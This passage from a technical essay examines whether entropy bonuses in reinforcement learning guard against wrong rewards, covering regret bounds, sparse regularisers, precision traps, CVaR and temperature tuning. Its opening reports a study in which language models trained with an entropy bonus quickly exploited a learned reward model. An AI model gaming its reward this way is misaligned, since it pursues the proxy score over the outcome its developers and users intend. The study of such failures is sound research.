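Most of these results concern a penalty for departing from a trusted reference, but plain entropy tests the soft-policy view more directly. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus when training language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model learned from comparisons. They varied the size of the bonus and the learning rate, then had another language model judge the summaries against reference summaries.

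At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with the KL penalty, the entropy bonus failed at every size they tried. The models quickly began to exploit the reward model. Results at lower rates depended on the model:

| Model | Learning rate with the entropy bonus | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10⁻⁷ | Stable and better than before training, but similar with no bonus at all |
| 2.8 billion | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Worse than or no better than before training, for every size of bonus |
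| 6.9 billion | 10⁻⁷ | Stable |

Entropy also fell during the stable runs and rose during those that exploited the reward model, the opposite of what we would expect if it were a safeguard. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy accompanies reward hacking in this setting and doesn't prevent it, although they note that this part of their evidence is only correlational.

The theorem about an adversarial reward doesn't help here, because plain entropy corresponds to a uniform reference policy. Suppose a summary has 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A uniform policy has an entropy of 541 nats, and nearly all its output is gibberish. If a sensible summariser has an entropy of 100 nats, its guaranteed reward at a zero budget is 441α below its inferred reward. Moving towards gibberish improves the guarantee, but a reward model trained on real summaries is least reliable there. A penalty on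 KL divergence from the original language model heavily penalises that move, as it did the adversarial string that Kwa and colleagues found.

The experiment had only one training run per setting, so chance may explain why the middle-sized model did worst. The researchers also divided the bonus by summary length, to stop models from collecting more of it just by writing more, so the agents weren't maximising exactly the soft objective. The results also depended on the learning rate, while the best policy for an objective doesn't, which suggests that the stable runs stopped well short of the optimum. Staying near the starting point may have been what protected them.

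Two papers on other kinds of training found practical problems with the entropy bonus, though neither tested a wrong reward. In *Re:Form* (2025), which trained a model to write formally verified programs, the bonus improved the model's score with 128 attempts per problem. It also raised the share of outputs in which the model kept writing after completing the program from 1% to about 80%. In *Magistral* (2025), a bonus of one fixed size let entropy fall when a model trained on mathematics alone, but made it rise excessively when the data also included code. A designer who worked out the right temperature for the expected reward errors would still have to retune the bonus for each dataset to get the intended amount of randomness.

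## What randomising costs

A soft policy sometimes takes actions it ranks below the best one. If the inferred reward is right, those choices lose reward and protect against nothing. Defenders of soft policies accept this loss in exchange for protection if the inferred reward is wrong. Critics reply that the loss is large in some tasks, and that a single bad action can do damage that a high average reward doesn't make up for.

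### The price when the inferred reward is right

The soft policy π_α has the highest possible total of expected reward and α times entropy. The hard policy has zero entropy, so its total is just its expected reward, r*. Therefore

r* ≤ E[r] + αH(π_α)

where E[r] is the soft policy's expected reward. The soft policy's loss, r* − E[r], is at most αH(π_α), and the entropy of a choice among A actions is at most log A. So the loss is at most α log A per step. With α = 0.1 and ten actions, that is 0.23 per step, or 23 over 100 steps without discounting.

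In a single state, the true loss is always well below this limit. With ten actions and α = 0.1, the loss peaks at 0.11, when the other nine actions are each 0.21 worse than the best. With a smaller gap, the agent loses less reward each time it takes one of them, and with a larger gap, it takes them less often.

Over many steps the loss can come much closer to the limit, because a soft agent will give up reward to reach places where it has more choices. Suppose it first chooses between two routes, each 100 steps long. One route allows a single action at every step. The other allows ten equivalent actions at every step but earns 22.5 less reward in total. At α = 0.1 the extra entropy adds 23.03 to the agent's objective, so the agent takes the lower-reward route more than 99% of the time and loses 22.4 in reward on average.

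α log A limits both how much reward the soft policy can give up when the inferred reward is right and how much the inferred reward can overrate a single action in the zero-budget robust set. Raising the temperature therefore raises both limits. In the two-action example at α = 1, the soft policy gives up 0.27 if the inferred reward is right, and its guarantee is 0.31 higher than the hard policy's. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the bad cases are, which a worst-case theorem doesn't measure.

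A good reference policy reduces the loss from randomising. If a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, the same argument shows that the loss in one state is at most α log(1/π₀(a*)), where π₀ is the reference policy and a* is the best action. If the reference policy takes the best action half the time and α = 0.1, the loss is at most 0.07, however many other actions there are.

### Small probabilities over many steps

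A soft policy gives every action some probability, including the disastrous ones. The odds of a disastrous action against the best one are exp(−g/α), where g is the gap between their inferred values. To keep those odds below one in a million, the gap must exceed α log 1,000,000, or about 13.8α. If there are a thousand disastrous actions, a gap of about 20.7α for each keeps their combined odds that low.

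These probabilities build up if one disaster is enough:

| Gap in inferred value | Chance per step | Chance within 1,000 steps | Chance within 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6α | 1% | almost certain | almost certain |
| 6.9α | 0.1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 13.8α | one in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 20.7α | one in a billion | one in a million | 0.1% |

A defender can fairly reply that under a correct reward, a disastrous action is far worse than the best action, because an agent that plans ahead also counts the future reward it would lose. An action that is worse than the best by g adds at most g exp(−g/α) to the expected loss. This is never more than 0.37α, and it is tiny when g is large compared with α.

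That reply holds only if the inferred reward gets the size of the disaster right. Suppose α = 1 and the inferred reward puts an action 6.9 below the best one, when its true reward is 10,000 below. The inferred reward ranks the two actions correctly but underestimates how bad the second one is. The soft policy takes the bad action once in 1,000 steps and loses about 10 per step on average, while the hard policy never takes it and loses nothing. So a soft policy is exposed to errors about actions that a hard policy would never take. An error of this size is also far outside the robust set unless the designer allows an equally large budget.

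### Keeping some actions out

Soft policies add more noise in some states than in others. In Eysenbach and Levine's navigation task, described earlier, the soft policy randomised much less near the penalised regions. But it did so because the reward included the penalty, and a hazard missing from the reward would not have reduced the randomness.

Another reply is to change the measure of entropy. *Tsallis entropy* is a family of measures that includes the ordinary kind as a special case. One member, scaled for convenience, is

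½(1 − Σ π(a)²)

Maximising expected reward plus α times this quantity gives

π(a) = max(0, (r(a) − τ)/α)

where the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Any action whose inferred reward is at least α below the best gets a probability of exactly zero. With rewards of 2 and 1, the agent takes the second action 25% of the time at α = 2 and never at α = 1. The price is also lower for a given α, at most α/2 per step for any number of actions, though this is partly because the same α buys less spreading.

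A *sparse* regulariser like this one gives up some of the protection. Its robust set is different, as Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 of other entropies in general. It also weakens the argument from searching for an unknown goal, because an agent that never tries an action can't find out that it was the right one. The policy can still take a disastrous action that the inferred reward places within α of the best.

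If the designer can identify a disastrous action in advance, a hard constraint is simpler. Removing the action from the agent's options gives it zero probability at any temperature, and the agent can still randomise over the rest. A limit on the *expected* cost is weaker, since it still permits rare disasters. A KL penalty also gives zero probability to any action that the reference policy never takes, even if nobody has identified the action as dangerous. This seems to me the best reply for hazards that the inferred reward misses, but it also rules out any good action that the reference policy never takes.

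### Tasks that need precise actions

Randomising hurts performance most when success depends on a narrow range of actions. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows why with a small example. An action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, any negative number leads to a good state and any other number leads to a bad one. In the good state, actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1.

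The best plan is obvious and earns 1. But a sensible agent can use only a tenth of the range of actions in the good state, while it can use the whole range in the bad state. At α = 1, the wider range adds log 10 = 2.30 in entropy, which outweighs the loss of 2 in reward. With a discount of 0.99, the soft value is −0.603 for going to the good state and −0.304 for going to the bad one.

These values imply that the exact soft policy goes to the bad state 57% of the time, for an average reward of about −0.15. Soft actor-critic did worse in the experiment. Its policy had a single peak, so it couldn't split its probability between two separate ranges of actions, and the peak settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

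Lowering the temperature below about 0.87 fixes the problem in this example. But a tenfold increase in the required precision adds another 2.30α to the entropy bonus the policy loses, and so does each further step that requires the same precision. The limit of α log A does not apply here because it assumes a finite number of actions. With continuous actions, entropy falls without limit as the policy becomes more precise.

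Zhang and colleagues turn the example into a theorem. Between a chosen state and each state that can follow it, they insert an intermediate state. Some of the actions there continue to the original next state, and the rest end the episode with a poor reward. An ordinary agent simply continues, so its best policy doesn't change. A soft agent's value for the intermediate state depends on how wide the two ranges of actions are, so the designer of the trap can set that value at will. With traps throughout the problem, the soft policy can match the worst policy of the original problem while the ordinary optimum stays where it was. (The theorem claims that the soft policy at the chosen state can follow any distribution over actions. That is too strong, because the added states can't separate two actions with the same reward and the same next state.)

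The researchers also compared soft actor-critic with PPO on six simulated control tasks, because a constructed trap doesn't show that real tasks contain such traps. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle along a curved track, flying a quadrotor by setting the speeds of its four rotors, and walking a four-legged robot with eight joints. Soft actor-critic did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. It could fly the quadrotor when the researchers simplified the controls to thrust and pitch, but always failed with the realistic controls.

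The two algorithms differ in many ways besides entropy, so the more informative test is one that changed only how soft actor-critic used entropy. The researchers trained two estimates of each action's value, one that counted future entropy and one that didn't. Where the two disagreed strongly, the agent followed the plain estimate. They did the same with soft Q-learning, another algorithm that maximises entropy. These are average returns, with standard deviations:

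| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopping robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Soft actor-critic, automatic α | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| Soft actor-critic, adaptive | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning, adaptive | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

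The adaptive versions did better on both tasks that need precision. The results vary widely, and for soft actor-critic on the vehicle task the improvement over the fixed α is about as large as the standard deviations, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but all four favour the adaptive versions. The adaptive agents kept the entropy bonus for the current choice and dropped only the value of later entropy. This supports the explanation in the small example, where the agent goes to a worse place because it will have more freedom there.

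At one point on the vehicle task, for instance, the car was about to leave the track. The plain estimate was higher for braking and steering back, which is what PPO did. The soft estimate was higher for an action that took the car further off, towards states where almost all actions were about equally bad, so the policy could act randomly without losing much reward.

All these tests used correct rewards, so the results show how entropy affects performance, not how well it protects against errors in the reward. They also show that entropy can improve performance during training. On the wall task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while the entropy bonus pushed soft actor-critic round it.

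### The worst outcomes can get worse

People who want protection often care more about the worst outcomes than the average. A common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction β of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of episodes.

Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any temperature and any β between 0 and 1, an entropy bonus can make CVaR worse by any amount. They do this by constructing problems in which the soft policy's CVaR is lower than the ordinary optimal policy's by that amount.

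The construction offers a choice between a certain return and a gamble with a slightly lower average. Suppose the certain return is 1, and the gamble returns −1,000 with probability 10% and 112.21 otherwise, for an average of 0.99. The ordinary agent always takes the certain return, so its CVaR is 1. The soft agent, at α = 1, gambles 49.75% of the time because the two averages are almost equal. Almost 5% of its episodes then end at −1,000, and its CVaR at β = 5% is −995. Making the bad outcome worse and the good one better, with the same average, can lower the soft agent's CVaR without limit.

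However, the ordinary agent is safe here only by luck. If the gamble's average were 1.01, the ordinary agent would always take it, and the soft agent would take it about half the time. At β = 20%, the ordinary agent's CVaR would be −444 and the soft agent's −251. Neither agent accounts for risk. The theorem therefore disproves the general claim that entropy reduces risk, but it doesn't show that entropy usually increases it.

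In this theorem, the outcomes are random and the agent knows the reward. The same numbers could also describe an uncertain reward. Suppose one action is known to be worth 1, and another has an inferred reward of 0.99 that might be wrong by 1,000. The soft policy treats them as nearly equal because its probabilities depend only on the scores and the temperature, not on how reliable each score is.

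### Choosing the temperature

In principle, the designer should set the temperature from the size of the errors to be covered, but the designer doesn't know that size. If one of ten actions might be overrated by 1, covering that error at a zero budget requires α to be at least 1/log 10 = 0.43. At that temperature, the soft policy can lose up to 0.48 in a single state if the inferred reward is right.

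In practice, people set α in other ways, most simply by fixing one value. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 for soft actor-critic in all their control tasks. The scale of the rewards varied widely between tasks, so the same α was effectively a higher temperature in some than in others.

Many implementations instead adjust α during training until the policy's entropy meets a target. Eysenbach and Levine suggest reading the target as a lower limit on the size of the robust set in their theorem about changed dynamics. This reading doesn't help much with reward errors. Doubling all the rewards makes the automatic method double α, which leaves the policy the same. The set of covered errors doubles in size without any new information about the real errors. Automatic tuning also didn't reliably reduce the loss from randomising in the control tasks above, where it helped with the vehicle and hurt with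 the quadrotor.

A third way is to limit how much reward to give up, as Ashlag and colleagues did with their limit of 5%. This suits a designer who can measure the lost reward but not the risk that randomising protects against. They also tried a range of temperatures for state entropy on the pushing task with an obstacle. Success rose with the temperature and then levelled off, so past some point a designer gives up more reward for no extra protection.

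A soft policy may give no protection if its temperature is too low. Eysenbach and Levine tested soft policies on simulated robots whose masses had changed since training. With a large entropy bonus, the soft policies did at least as well as two methods designed for robustness. Eysenbach and Levine count this in favour of soft policies, because the other methods need extra components, but they acknowledge that someone still has to choose the temperature.

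### Testing without the randomness

One way to avoid the loss from randomising is to train a soft policy and then always take its most probable action, or its average action if actions are continuous. Eysenbach and Levine observed in 2019 that many papers evaluate soft policies this way, and took this as a sign that the researchers didn't really want a stochastic policy.

With one state, this gives the hard policy. In the two-action example, it recovers the 0.27 of lost reward, but the guarantee falls from 1.62 to 1.31. The theorem assumes that the adversary can't predict which action the agent will draw, but the adversary can predict the action of a deterministic policy.

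Over many steps, the deterministic version of a soft policy can do worse than either the soft policy or the hard one. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, the action with the highest soft value leads to the bad state, because soft value includes the entropy of later actions. The deterministic version of the exact soft policy takes that action but never randomises afterwards. It earns −1 every time, compared with about −0.15 for the soft policy and 1 for the hard one.

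Some benefits of soft training may remain when the trained policy is made deterministic. An agent that has practised with noisy actions has had to cope with disturbances, and Eysenbach and Levine give this as one reason to expect soft policies to be robust. This helps an agent that slips or gets pushed, but it does not protect against an agent reliably pursuing the wrong goal. Benchmark scores from deterministic versions leave out the reward that random actions would have lost, so they overstate how well soft policies perform when their actions stay random.
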